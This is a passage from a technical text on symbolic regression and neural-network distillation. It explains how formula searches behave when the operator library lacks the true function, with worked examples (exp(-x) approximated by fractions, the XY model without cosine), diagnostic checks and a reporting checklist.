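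For larger models, *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) fitted Python programs to attention heads, the units that determine how much each token draws on the others. A language model was given examples of a head's attention pattern and wrote a program to predict the pattern from the text. The programs could use all of Python and tools for parsing sentences, so a missing operator is not a practical concern. But the only candidates are programs the language model generates, and those were often a poor match for the intended head. In GPT-2, a program written for another head fitted better in 95.8 percent of cases.

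Replacing a quarter of the heads with their best programs raised perplexity by as little as 16 percent on average, and Hayes and colleagues could replace 30 to 40 percent without a significant loss on question-answering tests. They conclude that the programs almost completely capture the role of those heads, but their controls support a weaker conclusion. On the same tests, deleting the heads had nearly the same effect as replacing them until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. Many of the programs mostly attend to the first token, and such heads may contribute little. As with Qwen's layers, the parts that were easiest to replace were often ones that could be removed with little effect. The programs do better than deletion only once they replace heads whose removal would hurt performance. They also predict only where a head attends, while the information it passes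 on still comes from the original weights.

Some researchers build the formulas into the network during training. *T-SHRED* (2025), which concerns physical data, changes the attention heads so that each fits a sparse differential equation to the network's internal variables.

Exact recovery is possible when a network follows an explicit plan. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes networks that play the game Breakout using weights written directly by language models, without training. Two AI agents independently translated the best network into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. That network uses only 4 percent of its possible weights, and many of those are large, so its units switch fully on or off. A network trained to play the same game uses nearly all of its weights, most of them small.

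## What the search returns when the true function is outside the library

When the library lacks an operator that the true function needs, the result of the search depends on how well the other operators can replace it. There are three possibilities:

1. The library can still build the function, but only at greater length.
2. The library cannot build the function, but some formula within the complexity limit stays close to it on the sampled inputs.
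3. No formula within the limit fits.

When the true function is outside the library, the search may return a longer equivalent expression, a close approximation, or a bad fit. The equivalent expression is possible only if the library's operators can be combined to build the function, and even then the search may return something shorter. A close approximation is the most misleading result because the formula is wrong even though the error is small. Only a bad fit is obvious, because its error is large.

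The tests of S2KAN, the Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) with library functions built in, include a clear example of a bad fit. One of the targets that Bagrow and Bongard used was 2·sin(x)·cos(y), with both inputs between −π and π. Their smallest network could only add a function of x to a function of y, so it lacked multiplication. An ordinary KAN of this shape had a median R² of −0.04, slightly worse than predicting the average every time. In all ten S2KAN runs, training removed every term. Nothing better was possible, because for any fixed x the product averages to zero over y, and for any fixed y it averages to zero over x. (These empty networks still scored 100 percent for symbolic fidelity, by a convention for networks with no active edges.)

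The sampled range can hide the same gap. If both inputs stay between −1 and 1, cos(y) varies only between 0.54 and 1, and 1.68·sin(x) accounts for 97 percent of the variance in the product. A researcher with only that data could easily conclude that y hardly matters.

### A fraction in place of an exponential

Suppose a component computes exp(−x) and the library is PySR's default, which can build only ratios of polynomials. A good one is

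(1 − x/2 + x²/12)/(1 + x/2 + x²/12)

which takes 13 nodes when written as 1 − 12x/(x(x + 6) + 12), well within PySR's default limit of 30.

| x | exp(−x) | Fraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.6065 | 0.6066 |
| 1 | 0.3679 | 0.3684 |
| 2 | 0.1353 | 0.1429 |
| 3 | 0.0498 | 0.0769 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.1045 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.302 |

For inputs between 0 and 1, the fraction has an R² above 0.99999. Its value falls to a minimum of 0.072 at about x = 3.5 and then rises back towards 1. As a model of radioactive decay, it would predict that most of the material eventually reappears. The constants 6 and 12 also don't correspond to anything in the decay, whose only parameter is its rate.

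A longer formula does not solve the problem. The next fraction of this type, with cubic terms, is

(120 − 60x + 12x² − x³)/(120 + 60x + 12x² + x³)

At x = 1 its error is more than 100 times smaller, but at x = 10 it gives −0.096. For large x, every ratio of polynomials behaves like a constant times a power of x, while exp(−x) falls faster than any power. Adding terms extends the range of good agreement, but the range is always finite.

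In distillation, the component may also depart from the exponential beyond its training data, because ReLU networks become almost linear there. The missing operator matters most to someone who wants the law behind the data or plans to use the formula on new inputs.

### The equation learner and division

The equation learner, a neural network introduced by Georg Martius and Christoph Lampert in 2016, shows how much one operator can matter outside the training range. Every unit in a layer of an ordinary network applies the same function, such as ReLU, but as Makke and Chawla explain, each unit in an equation learner has its own function from a library. Some units take one number and return, say, its sine, while others multiply two numbers. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them towards zero, and the remaining ones can be read as a formula.

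The 2016 version had units for sine, cosine, multiplication, the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) and the identity, which passes a number on unchanged, but none for division. When these units could express the target, as with the equations of motion of a simple pendulum, the trained network often found the right formula. It then stayed accurate well outside the training range, where ordinary networks failed.

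The formulas for the accelerations of a pendulum on a moving cart involve division, which the same network lacked, so it could only approximate them. Its predictions were good inside the training range, acceptable just beyond it, and badly wrong further out.

In 2018, Subham Sahoo, Lampert and Martius added division to the network. A denominator near zero produces a huge output that disrupts training, so they put division units only in the last layer and made them return zero when the denominator fell below a small threshold. They also penalized such denominators during training. The network could then express the cart equations, and from two random trials it learned the motion well enough to swing the pendulum upright. Makke and Chawla note that the extended version still left out exponentials and logarithms because of numerical problems, so a target containing either would still be outside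 the library.

### Experiments that remove operators on purpose

Kanaujia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Density Estimators for Unnormalized Distributions*, removed operators from libraries that had worked. They first trained a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how probable each state of a system is. In thermal equilibrium, a state's energy is minus the logarithm of its probability, up to scaling and an added constant. They therefore ran PySR and an equation learner on that logarithm to find a formula for the energy.

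They used two systems, each on an 8 × 8 grid. In the φ⁴ model, every site holds a number, and the energy is a sum over sites of

4x₀⁴ + 5x₀² − 2x₀x₁ − 2x₀x₂

where x₀ is the value at the site and x₁ and x₂ are the values at its neighbours to the right and below. In the XY model, every site holds an arrow that can point in any direction in the plane, and x is its angle. The energy is a sum of

−0.71·cos(x₀ − x₁) − 0.71·cos(x₀ − x₂)

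For φ⁴, Kanaujia and colleagues removed the ready-made powers but kept multiplication, so the library could still build the energy. For XY, they removed sine and cosine and kept only arithmetic, so it could not. The table gives mean squared errors against the true energies:

| System | Operators removed | Network | Search | Full library | Reduced library |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| φ⁴ | powers | 0.22 | PySR | 0.003 | 0.0085 |
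| φ⁴ | powers | 0.22 | equation learner | 0.07 | 2.29 |
| XY | sine, cosine | 9.79 | PySR | 4.83 | 8.84 |
| XY | sine, cosine | 9.79 | equation learner | 6.74 | 7.13 |

PySR recovered the φ⁴ energy without power operators in its library, as 3.89x₀⁴ + 5.15x₀² − 2.00x₀x₁ − 2.00x₀x₂. Writing a fourth power as x·x·x·x takes seven nodes instead of two, which was evidently not too long for the search. The error increased slightly, but this means little because PySR's error with the full library ranged from below 0.01 to 0.43 over 20 runs. A wrong term is also weak evidence of a missing operator, since six of those 20 runs gave formulas with no fourth-power term, several of them with a sixth power instead, yet all had an R² of at least 0.98.

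The equation learner did much worse on the same task. It could still express the energy, but it returned a long formula with nested sines and cosines and a large term linking diagonal neighbours, which do not interact. Its error was ten times that of the network it was supposed to describe.

In the XY experiment, the equation learner's accuracy hardly changed. Its R² was 0.87 with the trigonometric functions and 0.85 without them. The network's own errors were so large that losing the right operator made little difference to the total. PySR's R² fell further, from 0.92 to 0.81. Without sine and cosine, the equation learner's formula was

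0.46x₀² + 0.14x₁² + 0.17x₂² − 0.37x₀x₁ − 0.24x₀x₂ + 0.14x₁ + 0.11x₀

Kanaujia and colleagues interpret this as an approximate Taylor expansion, the polynomial that matches a function most closely near one point. The kinds of terms match, but the coefficients do not, since the Taylor expansion has −0.71 in front of both products. That expansion is accurate only when neighbouring arrows have nearly the same angle. The sampled angles cover the full circle, so the fit had to balance errors across the whole range.

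The compromise fails even within the sampled range. Turning an arrow through a full circle changes nothing physically. But if an arrow and its neighbours are at angle zero, adding 2π to the arrow's angle raises the total energy in this formula by 32, whereas the reported errors imply that the true energies have a standard deviation of only about 7.

Kanaujia and colleagues argue that misspecification is often a matter of degree, because a library can rebuild or approximate many missing functions. On this view, whether a library is adequate depends on how complex the replacement is. The φ⁴ result supports this, but the argument applies less well to the cosine. Multiplication gives x⁴ exactly for every x, but no polynomial, however long, keeps repeating as the cosine does, so the two libraries differ in more than formula length.

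### Weighted sums of ready-made functions

Some programs only fit a weighted sum of functions from a list. They cannot multiply two of the functions, put one inside another, or place a constant inside one. They may therefore be unable to represent a product even when both factors are on the list.

Makke and Chawla tested this approach on sin(x²)·cos(x) − 1, using 20 training points between −1 and 1. With the powers from x to x⁹, the result began

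−1 + 0.9x² − 0.5x⁴ − 0.13x⁶

and had an R² of 0.999 on test data. This is nearly the Taylor expansion around zero, whose coefficients are 1, −0.5 and −0.125. The fit is excellent, but the formula gives no hint of a sine or a cosine.

Adding sine, cosine, tangent, the exponential and the sigmoid to the list lowered the R² to −3.97. The longer list still had no way to multiply a sine by a cosine. Makke and Chawla suggest that the fits were poor because several functions in the longer list look much alike between −1 and 1. Even x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, which the search recovered exactly with the shorter list, had an R² of only 0.89 with the longer one. Adding functions to a library can thus worsen the fit when the library lacks a way to combine them.

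The program needed no products to fit cos(x₁) + sin(x₂). With sine and cosine in the library, it found the right formula with almost no error. With only polynomials up to the fourth degree, it found the right kinds of terms, but the error was about 30 percent. The coefficient of x₁² was −0.3 instead of the Taylor value of −0.5, because the program fits the whole sample rather than the neighbourhood of one point.

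Ye, Senftle and Li (2023), in *Operator-induced structural variable selection for identifying materials genes*, tested a related method called iBART. It builds candidate terms by applying operators to the inputs in several rounds, discards unpromising ones after each round, and finally fits a weighted sum. They generated data from x₁^1.7 plus noise with standard deviation 1. Each of the 100 runs had 250 examples and ten inputs between 0 and 3, nine of them irrelevant.

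The library contained exp, log and multiplication, which PySR could combine into exp(1.7·log(x)), an exact form of x^1.7. iBART allows adjustable constants only in front of finished terms, so it could not put the 1.7 inside the exponential. It selected x₁² in 98 percent of runs and x₁ in 87 percent, and its error was close to that of the true model. Ye and colleagues find this reassuring, at least for the setting they tested, because they want an accurate and readable approximation.

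The data could hardly have revealed the mistake. The quadratic that fits x^1.7 best between 0 and 3 is

0.547x² + 0.562x − 0.087

and it stays within 0.09 of the true function throughout that range, less than a tenth of the noise.

### When a network can use a spline instead

S2KAN lets an edge keep a spline as a dense fallback when the library functions do not suffice. Most symbolic methods have no similar fallback. Bagrow and Bongard tested how well S2KAN's fallback works on targets that contain functions missing from the library.

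Two of the targets were log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1), for x between 0 and 2, and √x, for x between 0 and 4. The library had polynomials, sines and cosines, but no logarithm or square root. The median R² was still above 0.99 for both targets on all three network shapes. On the two shapes with a hidden layer, between 78 and 100 percent of the active edges matched a formula of at most two terms within the stricter tolerance, compared with 6 to 17 percent for an ordinary KAN. The scoring library contained only x, x² and sine, so short combinations of the wrong functions fit these edges closely, and a readable formula does not prove that the search found the right function.

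The readable networks were less accurate, with median errors about 40 to 140 times those of the ordinary KANs. The good fits did not depend on the spline. For one of the two network shapes with a hidden layer, Bagrow and Bongard also trained networks that had polynomials, sines and cosines but no splines, and these had slightly lower errors on both targets.

In a second experiment, Bagrow and Bongard removed 1/x from the library and had S2KAN learn sin(x)/x for x between 1 and 15. With 1/x available, S2KAN had learned a sine on one edge and 1/x on the other. Without it, they trained five networks from different random starts, and all five fitted the data with mean squared errors below 0.00001. In three of them, one edge still learned a pure sine, and a spline on the other edge reproduced the missing function. A scaled and shifted 1/x matched that spline with an R² above 0.9999, while 1/x²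 reached only about 0.998. The other two networks kept splines on both edges and did not cleanly separate the sine from 1/x.

By comparison, none of five ordinary KANs separated the two factors. This suggests that having sine available during training helped isolate the missing function, even though 1/x was unavailable. But the task was favourable, because the network had exactly one multiplication and two edges. Once one edge represented the sine, only 1/x on the other could complete the product.

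Strong regularization (a heavy penalty on the number of parameters) can remove the fallback. With the penalty at 30 times its standard strength, the three networks that had isolated 1/x retained it, but the other two lost both splines and their R² fell to about 0.31. At that strength, keeping two splines improves the training objective if they reduce the mean squared error by a factor of more than about 440. Under the standard penalty they had reduced it by a factor of thousands compared with the failed fits, so keeping them should still have improved the objective. The penalty probably removed them early in training, before they had become accurate.

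A spline that reproduces 1/x does so only where there were data, so nothing constrains the network to follow 1/x outside that range, such as at x = 30. For the formula to hold there, a researcher has to recognize the curve and replace the spline with 1/x.

### What the substitutes have in common

These substitutes are most accurate where there were data, and usually fail beyond them. How soon they fail depends on how differently the two functions grow. In the table, the substitutes for √x and x^1.7 are the best-fitting quadratics, and the third is a Taylor expansion:

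| True function | Substitute | Range of good fit | Outside the range | True value there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x^1.7 | 0.547x² + 0.562x − 0.087 | 0 to 3 | 60 at x = 10 | 50 |
| √x | 0.343 + 0.686x − 0.0714x² | 0 to 4 | −7.0 at x = 16 | 4 |
| sin(x²)·cos(x) − 1 | −1 + x² − 0.5x⁴ − 0.125x⁶ + 0.082x⁸ | −1 to 1 | 8.0 at x = 2 | −0.69 |

The substitute for x^1.7 gets worse slowly because x^1.7 grows faster than x but slower than x². It is 20 percent too high at x = 10 and about 2.2 times the true value at x = 100. The substitute for √x has an R² of 0.993 between 0 and 4, but it begins to fall at x = 4.8 and is negative from about x = 10. The polynomial in the last row is off by only 0.002 at x = 1, but at x = 2 it is far outside the true function's range of −2 to 0.

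The constants in a substitute are also hard to interpret, because they depend on the sampled range as well as on the law. For x^1.7, the best-fitting coefficients of x² and x are 0.547 and 0.562 when the data run from 0 to 3, but 0.274 and 2.82 when they run from 0 to 30. The law's only constant, 1.7, appears in neither formula. A scientist who gave the linear term a physical meaning would be explaining a side effect of the sampling.

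The terms of the XY formula have the same problem. The true energy depends only on differences between angles, so it stays the same when every angle is measured from a different starting direction. The substitute formula contains squares of single angles that do not combine into squares of differences, so its predictions change with the starting direction.

### When a substitute is still useful

A substitute works well when its inputs stay in the range where it fits. Someone who replaces a component to save computation may not care whether the formula has the right form. For inputs between 0 and 1, the simpler fraction stays within 0.0006 of exp(−x), which is probably accurate enough for many purposes. But the formula can receive values outside the range used in the search if the layers before it continue to train or if the network is given unusual inputs.

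Physicists deliberately use approximations such as the classical kinetic energy mv²/2, which is the first term in a series expansion of Einstein's formula and is accurate at speeds far below that of light. This is safe because they know where the approximation stops being accurate. When a search returns a similar approximation, neither the search result nor its error on the recorded data shows where that approximation stops being accurate.

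A formula with the wrong operators can still show which inputs matter. Without sine and cosine in its library, the equation learner found a formula for the XY model that multiplies only the two pairs of neighbours that interact and leaves out the diagonal neighbour. iBART selected the one relevant input out of ten in every run, although it could not express the exponent.

A substitute can also predict better than the network it came from. In the XY experiment, both formulas without trigonometric functions were closer to the true energies than the network, with errors of 8.84 and 7.13 against the network's 9.79. Kanaujia and colleagues suggest that short formulas filter out some of the network's noise. As with the dark matter formula, these formulas gain accuracy but describe the network less faithfully.

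Some data may have no exact short law. Ye and colleagues applied iBART to the binding energies of single metal atoms on oxide surfaces, which depend on many physical properties at once. On held-out data, the average error of its formulas was 13 percent lower than that of the next best method. It makes little sense to ask which operator is missing from such a formula, since nobody expects the true relationship to be short. The formula summarizes the measurements, and its constants are fitted values rather than constants of nature.

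## Finding out that an operator is missing, and what to do about it

A researcher who distills an unfamiliar component has no true function to compare the formula with, and a low error does not prove that the library was adequate. Several other signs can point to a missing operator, but each can also come from noise, a search that stopped too early, or an entangled component, which computes only part of a relationship while the rest is computed elsewhere in the network.

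### A front that keeps improving

With an adequate library, the error on the Pareto front usually drops steeply at the right formula and then levels off. In Tan and colleagues' front for an inverse-square force, the error falls from 0.0260 at complexity 16 to 0.0128 at complexity 18, then only to 0.0125 at complexity 20.

A missing operator can prevent this levelling off. Take the earlier example of a component that computes exp(−x) and a library with only arithmetic. For x between 0 and 1, the series of fractions used there gives the following front, with rounded constants in the last row:

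| Complexity | Formula | Error at x = 1 | Selection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 4/(x + 2) − 1 | 0.035 | |
| 11 | 1 − 12/(x + 6 + 12/x) | 0.00054 | 1.04 |
| 15 | 24/(x + 12 + 50/(x + 10/x)) − 1 | 0.0000038 | 1.24 |
| 19 | 1 − 40/(x + 20 + 138/(x + 29.8/(x + 12.2/x))) | 0.000000015 | 1.38 |

The score rises at every step, so a program would select the longest formula it had found. With exp in the library, the front would end at four nodes. Roy and colleagues describe the general situation, in which a library may contain no best formula, only a sequence of formulas whose error approaches a limit without the formulas converging to a single one.

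Noise can hide this sign. If the recorded outputs are off by about 0.001, as they may be when a network only approximates the exponential, the front above levels off at complexity 11 and looks finished. A search that stops too early can also produce the sign when no operator is missing. If Tan and colleagues had stopped at complexity 16, their front would have ended while the error was still falling fast, even though the library contained everything the law needed. An entangled component can also give a long, slow decline, because each added term fits a few more of its bends. A front that is still falling is therefore a reason to search longer before changing the library.

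### Formulas that change between runs

If a new random seed or a new sample produces a different formula, the search may be choosing among several poor substitutes for a missing operator. But two formulas can look different and still be equivalent. In the grid models of Kanaujia and colleagues, the total energy is the sum of one local formula over every 3 × 3 patch. A term such as x² can belong to any of the nine sites, or be split among them, without changing the total. Comparing the formulas' predictions on new inputs is therefore safer than comparing how they are written.

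Retraining the network can also change the formulas. In the Lorenz experiment, the network learned its own three coordinates, so another training run could produce different formulas for the same motion.

When the predictions disagree as well, a control helps find the cause. Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on a model that had the true state, and this ruled out the library as the cause of their five gravity formulas. Getting the same formula every time does not prove that the library is adequate. For example, iBART kept selecting x² for data from x^1.7.

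### Patterns in the residuals

When an operator is missing from the library, a formula that approximates it with other operators tends to leave a regular wave in the residual (the component's output minus the formula's). For example, the quadratic that best fits √x between 0 and 4 is too high at 0, too low around 1, too high around 3 and too low at 4.

A common check is a whiteness test, which detects correlations between neighbouring residuals that independent noise would not have. It works less well in distillation than in ordinary data fitting. A component normally returns the same output for the same input, so there is no random noise, and every imperfect formula leaves a pattern in the residuals. With enough points, the test will reject nearly all of these formulas. The bends of a ReLU network leave patterns too. Distilling two networks trained from different random starts and comparing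 their residuals is more informative. If both show the same pattern, it probably comes from the formula, since the two networks are unlikely to bend in the same places.

Even with noisy data, a single test can miss a large error. *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?* (2026), which uses "operator" to mean a term in a differential equation, fits a diffusion equation to data that also contain a reaction term of strength h. The paper's main test detected the missing term in 28 of 30 runs at h = 0.16, in only 2 of 30 at h = 0.18, and in all 30 at h = 0.23. Whiteness tests on the same fits detected it in all 30 runs at h = 0.18. The paper does not explain the gap, but it is a good reason to use more than one test.

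### Failure outside the sampled range

A formula that substitutes other operators for a missing one usually fails outside the range of the data it was fitted to. But a ReLU component becomes nearly linear outside its training range, so even the exact law will disagree with it there. A fairer test is to fit the formula on the middle of the training range and check it at the edges. Failure at the edges doesn't prove that an operator is missing, because the search may have found the right form with slightly wrong constants, as short searches often do.

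Kanaujia and colleagues widen the range of their samples by adding random noise to them and evaluating the network at the new points. The samples otherwise consist mostly of probable states, and fitting a formula for the energy also requires improbable ones. But a network is trained on few improbable states, so the formula may reproduce the network's mistakes.

A formula's accuracy outside the fitted range is weak evidence that it is correct if it grows at a similar rate to the target function. For instance, the quadratic substitute for x^1.7 stays fairly close well beyond that range.

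### A different winner with a different library

The most direct check is to add the suspected operator and search again. This is often practical. Tan and colleagues, for example, distilled a message function in about 10 minutes on an Apple M4 Max chip.

If the new formula is both much shorter and much more accurate, as with exp in the example above, the operator was very probably missing. If the two libraries give formulas of similar length and error, we can't choose between them from the data. A worse result from the new library doesn't rule out a missing operator, since a larger library is harder to search. Because a second search may do better by chance, the old library should get as many new runs as the new one.

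When no library produces a short and accurate formula, the problem is probably the component itself. For example, more operators would not have turned the standard network's messages about electric charges into a force law. Tan and colleagues warn that, without suitable constraints, a network can spread one function over several components, and they recommend designs that force each component to do a distinct job.

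### The replacement test

These signs all concern the formula on its own. The replacement test checks whether the rest of the network behaves the same way with the formula as it did with the component:

1. Put the formula in the component's place.
2. Run both versions of the network on inputs that the search did not use, including unusual ones.
3. Change the values that enter the component, for example by inserting values from a different input, and compare how the two versions respond.
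4. Run the network with the component removed, as a baseline.

Step 3 matters when two of the component's inputs nearly always rise and fall together. A formula that uses the wrong one will still fit the recorded data, and you can detect the error only by changing one input without the other. Step 4 matters when removing the component hardly changes the network's behaviour, as with some layers of Qwen, because almost any formula would then pass.

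A formula that fits recorded data closely can still fail, partly because its errors can build up when the network uses it repeatedly. Suppose a component gives the speed of a vehicle. Formula A is off by 0.1 metres per second, too high one second and too low the next. Formula B is always 0.05 metres per second too high. B has a quarter of A's mean squared error, but after 100 seconds the position calculated from B is off by 5 metres, while the position calculated from A is off by at most 0.1 metres.

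Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, ran into this problem with a magnet that floats above a coil under the control of a neural network. They wanted to find inputs that make the system break a safety rule, which is called falsification. They trained a second network to predict how fast the magnet's state changes, then distilled it with the operators {+, −, ×, /, exp, sin, cos}. The formula of complexity 30 matched the rates of change best, but a formula of complexity 23 was more accurate when they simulated whole trajectories.

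They therefore choose the formula with the lowest trajectory error, after discarding any that are unstable in simulation or omit the control input. The comparison covers only one system and uses the same trajectories that trained the network. It also doesn't test for missing operators, since both formulas came from the same library.

Next, Kötz and colleagues have an optimizer use the formula to design an input that should break the safety rule, and they try that input on the system itself. This is a harsher test because an optimizer tends to exploit any error in the formula, so it checks the formula where it is most likely to fail. If the system doesn't break the rule, they add the new run to the training data and repeat the process. For two of the three rules, they found a real violation within four rounds in every attempt. For the third, they found one in 6 of 10 attempts. When they needed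 more than one round, it was usually because the optimizer had failed to finish, so the formulas seem to have been good enough for this purpose.

In Tan and colleagues' Lorenz experiment, whether the formulas looked better or worse than the network component they replaced depended on the test data. With the formulas, the network did worse on the held-out data but much better on trajectories with new starting points. The network had been trained on the first half of a trajectory, and the held-out data were the second half. Tan and colleagues suggest that the original network had learned piecewise rules that suited only that trajectory.

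The formulas passed as predictors of the system, but they do not describe the network accurately, because they differ from it most on the new trajectories, where they predict better than it does. They are still not the correct equations, because they contain cubic terms that do not belong in the Lorenz equations. Anyone running a replacement test therefore needs to state whether the reference is the original network or the true system.

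### Adding an operator or an input

If the evidence points to a particular operator, the obvious remedy is to add it, and PySR accepts custom ones. The cost is a larger search. It grows especially fast for methods that list every candidate term in advance. Ravi Kumar U and Sumitra S (2026), in *Neural Symbolic Regression Using Deep Learning and Sparse Modeling*, apply eight functions to each input and also multiply functions of different inputs in pairs. For F functions and d inputs, the number of terms is

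F·d + F²·d(d − 1)/2

With 10 inputs, eight functions give 2,960 terms and nine give 3,735. The work of selecting terms grows with the square of their number, so adding the ninth function increases it by about 59 percent. Many of the terms may be redundant.

Adding operators after seeing the results is riskier than adding them beforehand. If a researcher tries 20 irrelevant operators and each has a 5 percent chance of seeming to help by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. Testing on fresh data reduces this risk, and fresh data are easy to get in distillation because the researcher can run the component on more inputs. But fresh data from the same range cannot reveal that an operator is only a substitute for the right one if it fits well throughout that range. A researcher could even define an operator that copies the component's own curve. The formula would have no error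 and only two nodes, because complexity does not count what is inside an operator's definition, but it would explain nothing. An operator added late therefore needs some support besides the fit, such as a known mechanism or success on a component that was not used to choose it.

Adding a transformed input is a smaller change, which adds one symbol to the search but helps with only one quantity. For the concrete data, Bagrow and Bongard supplied the logarithm of age plus one, because engineers already knew that concrete's strength grows roughly with the logarithm of its age. In the S2KAN they examined, the four branches that mattered most for age used only this logarithm and not age itself, so the network selected the known form but did not have to discover it.

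Such inputs can contain specific knowledge. Tan and colleagues added 0.01 to the distance r in their particle experiments because the simulation's equations did. Someone looking for an unknown law could not have known to do that.

### Keeping a flexible curve

When nobody can guess the operator, a dense fallback, such as the splines that reproduced 1/x in S2KAN, can fit the missing part and show its shape. The researcher can then fit candidate functions to that single curve. The curve needs more parameters than a symbolic term would, and it helps only if the network isolates the missing function on a single connection.

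A network can drop all its splines without finding the right functions. All 30 S2KANs trained on the power plant data dropped all of theirs. In one of them, output falls with temperature because a decreasing polynomial feeds into a straight line plus a sine. Bagrow and Bongard point out that this reproduces the expected direction of the effect without identifying any thermodynamic mechanism.

### Local formulas

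Another option is to give up on a single formula and use local ones. SymTorch fits these with SLIME, a method by Kei Sen Fong and Mehul Motani. For a model f and a chosen input x*, SLIME looks for the formula s that minimizes

Σ π(z)·[f(z) − s(z)]² + M·Σ [f(z) − s(z)]²

The first sum runs over random points around x*, with weights π(z) = exp(−‖x* − z‖²/σ²) that shrink with distance. The second runs over the nearest recorded examples, and M sets their weight.

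Tan and colleagues found that SLIME matched models more closely than LIME, but they tested both on new points from the same neighbourhoods, so the result doesn't show how well either method does on inputs further away. Each formula covers only a small region, and a different input may need a different formula. Local formulas also make a missing operator harder to notice, because a short polynomial fits almost any smooth function over a small enough region.

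But several local formulas together can suggest which operator is missing. If a component computes √x, straight-line fits near x = 1, 4 and 16 have slopes of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The slope halves whenever x quadruples, which suggests a square root even if the library doesn't include one.

### Flexible families of functions

A researcher can also make the operator itself adjustable. Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, used Meijer G-functions, a family of integrals built from gamma functions. Different parameter values give exponentials, logarithms, cosines, arctangents and Bessel functions. In one simple case with a single parameter b, the integral equals x^b·e^(−x), so gradient descent can move smoothly from e^(−x) to x²·e^(−x) without choosing a new operator. Their method works as follows:

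1. Write the formula as a sum of G-functions, one for each input and one for each product of two inputs.
2. Adjust the parameters by gradient descent until the sum matches the model.
3. If the result has no familiar form, try small random changes to the parameters.
4. If that fails too, use a polynomial approximation.

On four test functions of one variable between 0 and 1, this method recovered the forms of e^(−3x), x/(x + 1)² and a Bessel function. The Bessel function is not elementary, and gplearn found only a quadratic that fitted it badly. For sin(x), however, the method returned a multiple of x^1.12, with a reported R² of 0.999. When the sampled range is short, the method can return a substitute even if its family of functions contains the right one.

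*Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili, 2023) describes three drawbacks. Gradient descent almost always ends at parameters for which the G-function has no familiar form. Evaluating one G-function takes 1 to 4 seconds. The sum in step 1 cannot express a product of three inputs.

*Learning outside the Black-Box* (Crabbe, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) needed fewer G-functions because it applied each one to a weighted sum of the inputs. Abroshan and colleagues object that this cannot represent x₁x₂. That seems too strong, because x₁x₂ equals ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4, which combines two functions of weighted sums. However, a reader would struggle to recognize the product in that form. Speed is a clearer problem, since fitting this version to a small network took 215 minutes, compared with 45 for Abroshan and colleagues' own method.

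Their method replaces G-functions with five ordinary ones that have adjustable constants: a cubic, an exponential, a sine, a logarithm and a fraction. For the target e^(−3x₀ + x₁), it found

0.854·exp(−2.438·sin(1.371x₀ − 0.0318) + 0.684x₁/(0.016x₁² + 0.204x₁ + 0.426))

Abroshan and colleagues count this as identifying the functional form. Although every part of the formula is readable, most of it is wrong. The exponential is correct, but inside it a sine replaces −3x₀ and a fraction replaces x₁. The cubic could have represented both linear terms exactly.

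### Reporting a distilled formula

A formula depends on its library, though this is easy to forget. Tan and colleagues call PySR "library-free" when they compare it with a method that fits weighted sums of listed functions, yet their own Lorenz search could use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Kötz and colleagues set a better example by listing their operators and search settings in a table and explaining that they left out logarithms and square roots because an undefined value could crash the optimizer.

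A report on a distilled formula can follow these steps:

1. Name the component and the inputs given to the search, including transformed ones, with the range and number of recorded examples.
2. List every operator with its complexity, any limits on arguments or nesting, the maximum formula size and the length of the search.
3. List the other libraries tried, and mark the operators added after seeing results.
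4. Print the whole Pareto front with its errors, and state the rule that selected the formula.
5. Repeat the search with several seeds and samples, and report how far the predictions differ. Run the same search on data from a known formula as a control.
6. Report the replacement test on new inputs and altered intermediate values, next to the result of removing the component. State whether the reference is the network or the true system.
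7. If the report includes symbolic fidelity, give the functions, the budget and the tolerance behind it. For ordinary KANs trained on the airfoil data, Bagrow and Bongard's median was 10.5 percent with one function per edge and a tolerance of 0.01, but 59.6 percent with three functions and a tolerance of 0.1.
8. Give the range of inputs over which the formula passed these tests, and print it next to the formula.
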